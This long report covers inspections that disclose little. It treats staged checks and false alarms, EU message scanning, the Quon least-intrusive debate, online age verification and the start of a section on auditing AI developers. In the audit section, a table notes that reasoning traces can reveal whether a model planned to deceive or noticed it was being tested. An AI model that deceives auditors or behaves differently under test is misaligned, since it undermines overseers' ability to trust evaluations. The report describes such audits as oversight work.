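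An ordinary program is preferable whenever the question can be written as code, because both sides can check how the program reaches its answer. An AI reader is more useful when otherwise a person would have to read all the data or nobody would read it. It is better to treat the AI's answer as a reason to look further than as proof of a violation.

### Whether machine reading is an intrusion

In a 2005 *Washington Post* article, the American judge Richard Posner argued that a computer sifting through people's communications does not invade their privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that the sifting keeps most private data from reaching an intelligence officer.

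The European Court of Human Rights took a different view in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception of communications. It held that the right to private life applies at every stage, including the automated ones, and that the interference with that right grows as the process moves towards a human analyst. It did not consider the interference at the first stage particularly significant if the authorities immediately discard part of what they intercept.

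The court's graduated view fits inspection better. Under the definition of disclosure used here, a machine that reads a letter, reports nothing about it and erases it has revealed nothing. But the letter's writer cannot watch the erasure and may be unable to check an attestation. Whoever controls the machine could later give it new questions. People who know that a machine reads their messages may also write less freely, even if no human ever sees them. A mistaken alert can also lead a person to read the messages.

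These concerns apply more to people than to organisations. An AI developer that lets an enclave read its model weights loses little unless the weights leak or the result is wrong, and it can hire experts to review the code. An individual usually has no such experts and no chance to negotiate which questions will be asked about their data.

The comparison with a drug dog is also limited because the dog sniffs a closed bag, while an AI system reads all the data and could report any of it if somebody changed its instructions.

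## Choosing among the checks and deciding when to look further

An inspector who knows how much assurance a risk requires, and what each check would disclose, can choose the least revealing check that gives enough assurance. A check that gives too little assurance is not worth running on its own, however little it discloses, because the inspected party gives up some privacy and the inspector still cannot rely on the answer. Assurance beyond the requirement does not justify extra disclosure, because the requirement already reflects the harm that a missed violation would do.

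In practice the inspector can follow six steps:

1. Fix the claim. State exactly what has to be true, of whom, and over what period. A vague claim is hard to confirm with anything short of a full search.
2. Set the requirement. This means a minimum detection probability, and also a limit on how many compliant parties may wrongly suffer a penalty.
3. List the available checks, with the detection probability, false-alarm rate and disclosure of each. Include the option of not checking at all.
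4. Set aside any check that another beats on both counts, giving more assurance for less disclosure.
5. See whether weak checks would meet the requirement in combination, including those from step 4.
6. Choose the check or combination that meets the requirement with the least disclosure.

Economists call the checks that remain after step 4 a *Pareto frontier*, because getting more assurance from them means accepting more disclosure. Trask and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off between privacy and verification to persist until new tools shift the frontier, so an inspector should repeat the procedure when better tools appear.

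Suppose a factory claims that it does not make a banned chemical. A questionnaire for its staff catches 60% of violators and discloses 5 units, a sealed sensor catches 80% and discloses 2, and a site visit catches 95% and discloses 50. The sensor beats the questionnaire on both counts. If the inspector must catch at least 75% of violators, the sensor alone is the best choice. If the requirement is 90%, only the site visit is enough by itself, but the sensor and the questionnaire together may also be enough.

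### Why combined checks must fail independently

If the sensor and the questionnaire fail independently, the probability that a violator escapes both is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. Together they catch 92% of violators and disclose 7 units, compared with 50 for the site visit. Although the questionnaire was the worst check on the list, it is still worth using because it catches some violators that the sensor misses.

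But suppose the sensor misses factories that make the chemical at night, when only a few trusted employees are present. The staff who answer the questionnaire may not know about it, so the questionnaire could miss the same factories. In the worst case, the two checks together catch only 80% of violators, the same as the sensor alone. To raise the total to 90%, the questionnaire has to catch at least half of the violators that the sensor misses.

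The inspector can test whether a sensor and a questionnaire miss violations independently by running both on the same known violations. Suppose the sensor misses 20 out of 100. If the questionnaire catches about 60% of all violations and the misses are independent, it should catch about 12 of those 20. If it catches only three, the two checks together catch 83%. A good result may not last, since a violator who knows about both checks can prepare for both. Checks that draw on different evidence, such as a chemical reading and a supplier's invoices, are harder to defeat with a single trick.

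False alarms also accumulate when the inspector acts on a flag from either of two checks. If the checks are independent and each wrongly flags 2% of compliant parties, together they wrongly flag nearly 4%.

### A staged inspection in numbers

An inspector can use a light check, which discloses little, to decide who needs a full inspection. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 parties are in violation. The light check discloses 1 unit about each party, catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of compliant parties. A full inspection discloses 100 units, catches 98% of violators and, for simplicity, never flags a compliant party.

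The light check flags about 209 parties, of whom 200 have done nothing wrong. The inspector then inspects those 209 fully.

| Procedure | Violators detected | Compliant parties wrongly penalised | Total disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check only | 95% | About 200 | 10,000 units |
| Full inspection of everyone | 98% | None | 1,000,000 units |
| Light check, then full inspection of those flagged | 93% | None | About 31,000 units |

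The light check alone detects enough violators for most purposes, but an inspector who relied on it would penalise about 20 innocent parties for every guilty one. The staged procedure avoids this while disclosing only about 3% as much as inspecting everyone fully. It catches 93% of violators because both stages must detect a violator (0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931).

This figure hardly depends on whether the two stages fail independently. The light check misses 5% of violators and the full inspection would miss 2%, so at most 7% can escape. The minimum is 5%, which occurs if the full inspection would miss only violators that the light check also misses. Detection is therefore between 93% and 95%.

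Nearly two-thirds of the 31,000 units come from full inspections of compliant parties. Halving the light check's false-alarm rate would save about 10,000 units, as much as redesigning the check to disclose nothing. The total also doesn't show how unevenly disclosure is distributed. Most parties disclose 1 unit, but the 200 compliant parties that the light check wrongly flags disclose 101 each.

If the requirement is 90%, the staged procedure meets it and the inspector should use it. If the requirement is 95%, it falls short. A more thorough full inspection would not help much, because the light check lets 5% of violators through before the full inspection begins. The inspector has to get at least 97% of violators as far as the full inspection, and there are several ways to do it:

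| Change to the staged procedure | Violators detected | Total disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Make the light check more sensitive, so that it catches 97.5% and wrongly flags 6% | 95.6% | About 71,000 units |
| Add another light check that fails independently, catches 80% and wrongly flags 2% | 97.0% | About 61,000 units |
| Fully inspect a random 39% of the parties that were not flagged | 95.0% | About 413,000 units |

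The additional light check discloses least, but its detection figure assumes that the two checks miss violators independently. If it catches only a fifth of the violators that the original check misses, detection is 94%, which is still below the requirement. Random full inspections disclose far more, but they work regardless of how the light check fails. An inspector who has tested the two light checks together should therefore add the second one. Otherwise, the inspector should probably make the original check more sensitive, after measuring how that affects its errors.

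The inspector can also reconsider the 95% requirement. If it came from the deterrence calculation described earlier, a heavier penalty would lower it. If it came from a limit on expected loss, a heavier penalty helps only to the extent that it makes violations rarer.

### Rules for escalation

In this example, a flag exposes a party to a hundred times as much disclosure, so the two sides should agree on the rules for escalation before the first check.

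The parties have to agree on what triggers a further inspection. A numerical threshold is better than an inspector's impression, because the inspector cannot adjust it after seeing whose result it is. Outside evidence, such as a tip or a satellite picture, can also be a trigger if the parties have agreed on what counts. None of these triggers proves a violation. Fewer than 5% of the flagged parties in the example are violators, so the inspector should treat a flag as a reason to look again and should not publish it.

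The inspector could first repeat the light check. If its false alarms are due to chance, a repeat clears all but about four of the 200 compliant parties and cuts total disclosure to about 11,500 units. But it also clears some violators, which lowers detection to 88%, below even the 90% requirement. And if a false alarm has a lasting cause, such as an unusual but lawful piece of equipment, the repeat will produce the same alarm. Asking the party for an explanation may work better, if the inspector can verify the answer.

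If crossing a fixed threshold automatically triggers a full inspection, nobody has to use judgement, so the inspector cannot single out a party it dislikes. If the decision does require judgement, someone other than the inspector should approve it. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal for orders to scan private messages, discussed below, a national authority would request an order and an independent court or administrative body would decide whether to issue it, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Orders would last at most 24 months for abuse images and 12 months for the grooming of children, and both providers and users could appeal.

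Refusal needs a consequence, or every violator will refuse. The violator in the earlier example gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 if caught. If refusing the full inspection loses him only 3, he will refuse when flagged, and the chance of being caught needed to deter him rises from one in six to two in five. But a compliant party may also refuse, because a full inspection would reveal a trade secret worth more to it than a pass. A refusal therefore shows only that the claim remains unconfirmed, and the party loses whatever depended on the claim, such as a licence or entry to a building. Before that happens, the inspector should consider any other check the party offers that gives equal assurance, much as managed access lets the host at a chemical plant offer alternatives.

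Finally, the process needs a deadline, so that an inspector cannot keep a compliant party under suspicion indefinitely and a violator cannot stall until the evidence is gone. If the full inspection clears the party, the inspector should delete what it learned, and the same evidence should not justify another inspection. The parties should agree beforehand on a default outcome in case doubt remains at the deadline. They should also count the alarms that turn out to be technical faults, because otherwise a violator could cause harmless faults on purpose until inspectors stopped investigating alarms.

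### False alarms and the scanning of private messages

False alarms caused most of the disclosure in the staged example, and they are also central to a dispute in the European Union over scanning private messages for child sexual abuse. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law, introduced in 2021, let providers scan voluntarily. It expired in April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a new version adopted in July runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Negotiators were still arguing about permanent rules in early December.

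Providers look for three things: copies of known abuse images, new abuse images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. To find known images, software compares each file's digital fingerprint with a list. To find new images or grooming, an AI system has to judge unfamiliar content, which is much harder to do reliably. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives error figures for 2024 that providers calculated in different ways:

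| Provider | Share of flags that proved wrong | What the provider counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Human reviewers did not confirm a match with a known image |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | The company restored the content after a user appealed |
| Yubo | 13% | Moderators took no action on a case flagged as grooming |

Meta's figure omits any error that a user did not appeal, so the true share may be higher. Like the Tribune's figure for drug dogs, all three figures are shares of flags and do not measure the chance that an innocent message raises an alarm. That chance matters a great deal when nearly everyone scanned is innocent. Microsoft reported scanning 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identifying about 26,000 as abuse material. The Commission puts the false-alarm rate of some tools as low as 1 in 50 billion. At that rate, scanning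 9.6 billion items would probably produce no false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged one item in 1,000 would produce 9.6 million false alarms, or about 370 for every item that Microsoft identified.

The two sides in the dispute often seem to have different tools in mind. In an open letter summarised in netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), more than 600 researchers warn that present methods, including the matching of known images, could expose the private data of millions of innocent users. Nearly 500 researchers made a similar case in 2025 and added that small alterations to an image can defeat the best detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, a reply to an earlier letter, points out that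 speed cameras and drug dogs also make mistakes, and that people respond by designing procedures to protect the innocent. It says that critics predicted a flood of false alarms from PhotoDNA, a widely used image-matching program, and that this did not happen.

The Centre's argument is persuasive for known images, but weaker for new images and grooming. Human review is one of the main protections for innocent users. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, the EU rules expressly require a person to confirm a suspected new image or grooming case before the provider reports it. This keeps many false reports from reaching the police, but by then the reviewer has looked at somebody's family photograph or read a teenager's conversation. Yubo's figure implies that its moderators took no action on 13 of every 100 cases they examined. A count of disclosures would include those 13 as full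 inspections.

A provider can make its tool less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more abuse. Choosing the right setting also requires knowing the probability of detecting abuse, but the providers' error figures cover only false alarms. The Commission also received no information about whether providers scanned in the least intrusive way. It concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether the exemption was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, the campaigner Patrick Breyer objects that lawmakers should not make the scheme permanent based on data that the Commission itself calls insufficient. He is right that a lack of contrary evidence means little when providers have not supplied the evidence. Still, the Commission reports that authorities identified thousands of children during the period,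 although some national figures include cases unrelated to scanning.

According to a leaked German diplomatic cable, at least nine governments want permanent rules that let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants the rules to limit searches to known images and to specific users, with approval in advance. Searching only for known images would prevent most false alarms but miss new abuse. The limit to specific users would keep people whom nobody suspects from being searched, but it would also miss any offenders among them.

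Encryption creates a further gap. Reports about the EU that came from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. The U.S. clearing house that receives the reports attributes the global decline partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption. Scanning unencrypted messages will not catch an offender who switches to an encrypted app. Scanning messages on the user's phone before encryption would close this gap, but it would also check every private conversation. The German bar association warned on 2 December that a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council would remove the express protection for encrypted messages and could permit such scanning.

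### Whether the law demands the least intrusive check

American constitutional law does not require the selection rule. In *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the police chief of Ontario, California, wanted to know whether the monthly limit of 25,000 characters on officers' pagers was too low for their work. He obtained transcripts of two months of messages from two officers who had exceeded it. Many of Sergeant Jeff Quon's messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. The department allegedly disciplined him.

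An appeals court ruled the search unreasonable because the chief had simpler options. He could have told Quon that for one month the pager was for work only and the department would read everything, asked Quon to count the characters himself, or let him black out personal messages first. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, saying it had "repeatedly refused to declare that only the 'least intrusive' search practicable can be reasonable". It reasoned that judges looking back at a search can almost always think of a less intrusive one, so requiring the least intrusive search could prevent nearly all searches. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office lists earlier decisions that took the same position, in cases about a border detention, an arrest and a stop at an airport.

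The Court still weighed intrusiveness. It held that the search was not excessive, partly because the department had asked for only two months of transcripts and an investigator had removed the messages Quon sent off duty. But a lieutenant, the chief and Quon's supervisor had already reviewed the transcripts, so removing the messages protected him from only one further reader.

The Court's worry about hindsight applies less to an inspector who lists the options beforehand. The selection rule also considers only checks that give enough assurance, which excludes some milder options. Quon's own count, for example, would have been weak evidence because he had an interest in how the department classified his messages. But the chief needed only the totals for work and personal messages. A clerk from outside the department could have sorted the messages and reported the two totals, so nobody who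 worked with Quon would have read his messages.

European law comes closer to the selection rule. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must be necessary and proportionate. Courts applying this test ask whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as effectively, and then whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. The Commission's scanning proposal would similarly restrict orders to the least intrusive technologies available. In India, authorities may not order a messaging service to identify who first sent a message if less intrusive means would work.

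The European test can also rule out a check that the selection rule would allow. Suppose that the only way to detect a minor offence with enough assurance is to record everyone's movements. The rule would select that check because no other gives enough assurance, but a European court can still decide that the offence does not justify it. Diab writes in *An Open Letter on Bill C-22* that the EU's Court of Justice has rejected general retention of data about whole populations' communications as disproportionate. After step 6, an inspector should therefore ask whether the benefit of the chosen check justifies what it reveals. If it does not, the inspector should accept a lower requirement or find another way to reduce the harm.

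### Violations that nobody thought of

A narrow check misses whatever nobody thought to ask about, and the search in *Quon* shows how much that can be. The chief asked about a character limit and discovered that an officer was exchanging as many as 80 messages in one working day, very few of them about police work. He would have learned the scale of this from an outside clerk's two totals, but not the explicit content. The full transcripts also exposed messages from Quon's estranged wife, a colleague he was having an affair with, and another officer, none of whom the chief was checking.

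An inspector can recover some of this benefit by setting aside part of the disclosure for open-ended inspections of randomly chosen parties. In the staged example, 50 such inspections would add 5,000 units. If 5% of the parties were doing something harmful that nobody had foreseen, and the inspectors would recognise it on sight, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one case. Like any random sample, these inspections would usually miss rare problems. If only 10 of the 10,000 parties were doing it, the chance would be about 5%.

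Sealed records help with rare problems. If parties commit to their full records now, an inspector who later learns of a new kind of violation, perhaps from an employee, can ask a new question about the past without having read everything at the time. The parties must agree in advance who may add questions and how many.

Neither remedy deals with a violation that is rare, catastrophic and hard to foresee. When such violations are a serious possibility, the inspector has good reason to write a broader claim in step 1 and accept the extra disclosure. The objection is much weaker for a familiar rule such as an age limit, because people have had a long time to learn how others break it.

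### Discreet checks that lead to more checking

Making a check less revealing also removes a reason not to use it. After *Place* and *Caballes*, American police could have a dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop without any suspicion of drugs.

Frequent use can cancel the reduction in disclosure. The staged procedure discloses about 31,000 units each time, so running it every week would disclose 1.6 million units in a year, more than a single full inspection of everyone. If false alarms were independent from week to week, a compliant party would also have a 65% chance of undergoing at least one full inspection during the year.

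A check can also be expanded to look for more than it did at first. Software that matches images against a list will look for other images if somebody changes the list. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, disputes child-protection campaigners' assurances that the tools find only abuse material. The scope of the EU's proposal has changed several times. Early drafts covered text and audio, a July 2025 draft covered only images and web links, and lawmakers later added text again. Researchers argue in a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* that the wider scope "opens the door" to examining more of people's conversations with no guarantee of better protection.

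More checking may be a clear improvement if a discreet check can detect a serious violation that previously went unchecked because the only available inspection was too intrusive. The danger is that inspectors will approve each check because it reveals so little, and nobody will add up the total disclosure. If there were an annual limit on each party's total disclosure, an inspector who wanted a weekly check would have to justify the disclosure from all 52 checks.

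An expiry date also helps. When the EU's temporary exemption lapsed in 2026, governments that wanted it back had to accept an express exclusion for encrypted messages. Parliament would have had much less leverage to narrow an authorisation with no end date. Still, lawmakers extended the exemption in 2024 and may now make it permanent, which supports the critics.

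## A worked case: checking age online

Websites now have to check the ages of very large numbers of people, and governments are still deciding how they should do it. By January 2026, 25 U.S. states had laws in force requiring pornography sites to verify age (Liu and Scheffler, 2026, *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*). Britain requires age checks for pornography too, and since December 2025 Australia has barred children under 16 from social media.

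The claim is usually "this user is at least eighteen". The violators are minors who pose as adults, and the detection probability p is the share of them that the check stops. A false alarm turns away an adult. A minor who fails the check normally loses nothing by trying, so the penalty F in the deterrence formula is close to zero. Lawmakers therefore have to set p by deciding how much harm to tolerate.

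### Five kinds of check

Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* and found that the same claim can rest on very different evidence. A site can accept a user as "old enough" based on a government document or a birth date that the user types in. The table compares five common checks, drawing on Liu and Scheffler and on *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026).

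| Check | Assurance | Who learns what | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Stops only minors who answer honestly | The site learns the answer, or a birth date | Nobody |
| Age estimated from a face | Varies greatly with the algorithm and the threshold | The site or its contractor receives a face image, unless the user's device makes the estimate | Adults who look young, and some people with disabilities |
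| Uploaded identity document | High if the document is genuine and belongs to the user | The site or its contractor learns name, address, birth date and document number | People without a document |
| Confirmation by a bank or other provider | High, because banks check official documents | The bank usually learns which site the customer is visiting, and the site may get a name or full birth date | People without such an account |
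| Credential proving only "over 18" | As good as the issuer's check, if the right person holds the phone | The site learns "over 18"; what the issuer learns depends on the design | People without a suitable phone or document |

An uploaded document is weaker evidence than the same document shown to a doorman. Contractors look for signs of editing, compare the layout with genuine licences, and check that the barcode on a U.S. licence matches the printed details. But many states' barcodes lack a digital signature from the licensing office, so software cannot prove that a photographed licence is real. Staff often review doubtful cases, but a good forgery can fool them. The user could also be uploading a parent's licence, unless the site asks for a selfie as well.

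A bank already knows its customer's age, so no one else has to see an identity document. But a bank asked to confirm a customer's age for a gambling site learns that the customer gambles.

### How often face estimation is wrong

Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance of document checks as high and that of face estimation as low to medium. NIST measures how developers' face estimation algorithms perform on photographs from U.S. immigration offices and other official collections.

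Even the best algorithm in the August 2025 edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) misjudged age by 2.2 years on average in immigration photographs of people aged 18 to 24. A site that accepted everyone who seemed to be 18 would therefore admit many 17-year-olds. NIST tests a policy called Challenge 25, in which the site accepts anyone who seems to be at least 25 and sends everyone else to another check. NIST calls a minor who passes a "false positive", which this report calls a missed violation, not a false alarm.

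Among the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition, the share of 17-year-olds who passed as 25 or older ranged from 1.9% to 52.2%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the lowest figure in the May 2026 edition as 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Biometric Update reported at the time that the lowest figure in the first round, in May 2024, was 4.7%. That 2024 figure matches NIST's result for 17-year-olds, so the 2026 figure is probably the same measure. The best algorithms have clearly improved since 2024, but the change since August 2025 is too small to mean much.

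The wide margin between 18 and 25 keeps minors out at the expense of young adults. The algorithm that passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, made by the French company Idemia, gave these results:

| Actual age | Passes with a threshold of 25 | Passes with a threshold of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 3.3% |

With a threshold of 25, about 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age another way. Face estimation therefore spares mostly older adults from showing a document.

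The averages also hide large differences between groups. One algorithm from the developer Innovatrics passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds overall, but it passed 17% of girls born in East Africa, 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe, and no boys born in Eastern Europe. A site using it would protect some girls much less than one would expect from the average.

Results on real websites are probably worse. Hanaoka and colleagues used archived photographs, so they did not test disguises, make-up or live sessions in which a child can keep trying. Algorithms also did worse on webcam photographs from border crossings than on those taken in offices, and photographs taken in a teenager's bedroom are more like the border ones. A child can also get around the check by pointing the camera at an older brother.

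Lueks and colleagues note that Australia's 2025 trial of age-checking technology described face estimation as privacy-friendly. They disagree, because a face is sensitive data that the company doing the check usually did not have before. The privacy risk depends greatly on whether the image leaves the user's phone.

### On the device or on a server

If the check runs on the user's device, the phone examines the document or face and sends the site only a statement such as "over 18". No contractor then holds a collection of documents that could leak, as happened at Discord. But Liu and Scheffler point out that the phone may be unable to check with the issuer whether a document is still valid, may be worse at detecting forgeries, and may be running software that somebody has tampered with.

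A remote server can examine documents more thoroughly, look for fraud across many users and apply the same rules to everyone. But the user has to send the document or face image to an operator who might keep or lose it.

If a third party checks the user's age at every visit, it generally learns which sites they use, and Lueks and colleagues consider this leak very difficult, perhaps impossible, to avoid. If the check happens once and the phone stores the result, the third party need not know about later visits, but a teenager then needs an adult's help only once to get around the age limit.

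A signed credential combines some of the advantages of checking on a server and checking on the phone. A server can check the evidence thoroughly before issuing the credential, and the phone can then answer each site without contacting the server. Because the issuer signs the credential, the site does not have to trust the phone's software. By contrast, a site can very easily use a plain age signal from the phone's operating system, which California will require operating-system providers to supply by 2027, but it cannot tell whether the signal is true.

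### Who is holding the phone

A proof of "over 18" shows that an adult obtained the credential but, as critics point out, it does not show who is using it now. Liu and Scheffler distinguish checks tied to a device from checks tied to a person. If a site remembers for 30 days that a browser belongs to an adult, anyone who borrows the laptop can get in. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint each time the phone presents the credential stops a child who has taken the phone, but not one whose brother unlocks it.

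Tennessee's law goes much further, requiring a site to match a live photograph of the user to the photograph on a state-issued document and repeat the check after at most 60 minutes. This makes borrowing much harder, since the adult has to stay nearby, but it also sends a face and a document to the checker repeatedly. The law also requires checkers to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" verification data, although 18 states forbid keeping personal information once the check is over. Liu and Scheffler warn that details such as a range of birth dates or part of a document number could still identify people when combined with other records.

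A platform could instead monitor how an account is used and ask for a new check if an adult's account starts to look like a child's. This might detect a borrowed account, but it requires monitoring everyone continuously. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracked their activity to guess their age.

### What a credential still lets others link

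The European Union is building the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a common system for storing official credentials on a phone and showing them in any member state. Lueks and colleagues report that its legal framework requires selective disclosure and requires that neither issuers nor sites can use the credentials to link a person's visits.

The batches of single-use credentials described earlier do not meet the second requirement, because an issuer can recognise its own credentials if a site hands them over. A government office or bank that issued them could then learn who had visited a pornography site. Zero-knowledge credentials prevent this.

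Some credentials are already in use. Liu and Scheffler list Apple Wallet and Colorado's state app among the systems that reveal selected facts, and Google Wallet among those that use zero-knowledge proofs. With the first kind, both the site and the user must trust the operator that vouches for the fact. Google's 2025 design avoids this by building a proof directly from the signed data in modern passports and identity cards. Lueks and colleagues caution that the design is highly complex, relies on very recent cryptography, and still needs review by other cryptographers.

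Parts of the European wallet were still unfinished in August 2026. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes the certification scheme from the EU's cybersecurity agency as an early draft. Sites must register what data they intend to request, and the wallet compares each request with the registration. If a site registered to ask only for "over 18" asks for a name, the wallet can warn the user. But testing concentrates on the wallet, not on the software sites use to check the answer. The European Commission has published such software, with a warning that it is a development tool and not ready for real services.

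### How the law sets the requirement

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending "indecent" material to minors online. One difficulty was that sites had no feasible way to check everyone's age and still let adults in. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. It treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. A law passes this test if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law, and if the law does not burden "substantially more speech than is necessary". Because of the word "substantially", a check could pass even if it reveals more than the least revealing alternative, much as in *Quon*.

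American state laws base the duty to check age on the risk of the content, since they apply to sexual material, but most ask only for a "reasonable" or "commercially reasonable" method and don't state an acceptable error rate. A site therefore cannot know whether an algorithm that wrongly passes 5% of 17-year-olds is good enough. Sixteen states expressly accept a government identity document, which gives a cautious site a reason to ask for one.

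European rules depend more on risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures to protect them, but does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The Commission's guidelines encourage effective age checks where the risk is high, as with pornography and gambling. The criteria for assessing a method are its accuracy, reliability, resistance to circumvention, intrusiveness and fairness. If several methods are about equally effective, the platform must choose the least intrusive one. This requirement is close to the selection rule in the previous section.

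Germany sets out the tiers most explicitly. Providers may show hardcore pornography and extreme violence only to closed groups of adults, whom they must reliably identify at the start and securely authenticate at each visit. For material rated 16 and over, a provider can use late-night scheduling, labels that parental-control software can read, or a light check such as asking for an identity card number. Britain requires "highly effective" checks for pornography and does not accept self-declaration. Like the identity levels discussed earlier, these tiers are only ranks, so a regulator still has to decide what detection probability each one implies.

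### A low-risk and a high-risk service

Suppose one in five visitors to each of two services is too young (q = 0.2), and a regulator will tolerate up to 0.2 units of expected harm per visitor (T = 0.2). The units are invented to show how the risk changes the choice of check.

One service shows films rated 16 and over, and each under-age viewer suffers 1 unit of harm (L). The expected harm without a check is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is within the limit, so the service should not check anyone's age. It can label its films so that parental controls can block them, which reveals nothing about adults. A stronger check would also exclude some eligible viewers, because many 16-year-olds look too young for a face check and have no identity document.

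The other service shows hardcore pornography, and the regulator puts the harm at 20 units. The required p is then 1 − 0.2/(0.2 × 20), or 0.95. Self-declaration is far too weak for this. In NIST's August 2025 results, only 8 of the 33 algorithms stopped at least 95% of 17-year-olds when the age threshold was 25. A site that used one of those eight would still need another check for most young adults.

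That leaves documents, banks and credentials. A credential can rest on the same evidence as an uploaded document or a bank's confirmation while revealing much less. Revealing less matters more here than for the film service, because a leaked link between a name and a pornography site could do serious harm. The best choice is therefore a zero-knowledge credential that is issued after a thorough check and that the user must unlock at each visit. In many American states, the site could lawfully demand an uploaded document instead.

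Adults without a credential need another way in, but each added route also gives minors another chance. Suppose 5% of minors can borrow an adult's unlocked credential, so the credential alone stops 95%. If the site also accepts anyone who passes the best face check, 1.9% of 17-year-olds get in by face and 5% of the remaining 98.1% get in by borrowing, so detection falls to 93.2%. A minor has to pass only one check, whereas a violator in the earlier factory example had to escape both. The regulator has to choose between missing its target slightly and excluding adults who have no suitable phone or document.

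Minors can also avoid the check by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their device appear to be in a place without age checks. If 20% of minors do so, a check that stops 95% of the others stops only 76% overall. Replacing it with one that stops 99% of the others, perhaps by matching faces to documents every hour, would raise the total only to about 79%, and every adult visitor would have to reveal far more.

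In that case, no check on the site can reach 95%, and the regulator has to accept a lower figure or reduce the harm in another way. Parental controls can stop a child from installing a VPN on their own device, and they require nothing from adults elsewhere. But they work only if parents turn them on. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute in which about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's smartphones.

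### The burden on adults

Even the least revealing age gate makes adults prove they are old enough before they can read or watch what they are entitled to see. In the example, the site has to check four adults for every minor. Some adults will leave rather than prove their age, because they distrust the site or do not believe the proof is anonymous. In a 2025 British poll by Ipsos, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% said they would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app.

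The check's false-alarm rate does not count people who leave before taking it, so a regulator that wants to know how many adults the check keeps out has to measure how many stop visiting as well as how many are wrongly refused. People who are wrongly refused also need a way to appeal. Ma and colleagues found that research on age checks rarely identifies who is responsible when a system wrongly excludes a young user, or what that person can do about it.

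## A worked case: auditing an AI developer

An auditor of an AI developer examines a single company but may have to confirm dozens of claims about it, from test scores to who can copy the model's weights, whereas a website that checks ages has to confirm only one fact about each of millions of people. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as an outsider's verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, based on deep but secure access to non-public information. They don't think publishing everything could replace an audit, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

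### What an auditor may need to see

With *black-box* access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers. *White-box* access adds the weights and the *activations*, the numbers the model calculates internally. *Grey-box* access is anything in between. The auditor may also want the *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes while working out an answer, and many records that are not part of the model.

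| What the auditor sees | What it helps to establish | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with safeguards on | How the model behaves for customers | Little, unless the model is unreleased |
| Answers, with safeguards off | The worst case if the safeguards fail | Dangerous material, such as working attack code |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model planned to deceive, or noticed a test | Text that a rival could use to train an imitation |
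| Activations and weights | Abilities or aims that the answers do not show | With the weights, the whole model |
| Training data and logs | What the developer trained the model to do | Personal data and trade secrets |
| Computing records | Whether there are unreported training runs | The size and timing of future models |
| Decision records | Whether managers followed their own rules | Business strategy and internal disputes |
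| Staff | How practice differs from policy | Anything the employee knows |

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so weights need much stronger protection than an organisation chart. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that giving technical information to auditors who report to a company's own board improves assurance but increases the security risk. They also expect findings about a model to cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits, which check matters such as who can stop a release, are cheaper, cause less delay and stay valid for longer.

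### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by *AI Assurance Level* (AAL), which reflects how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level includes the access given at the level below and adds more.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Possible now |
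| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, computing records, interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
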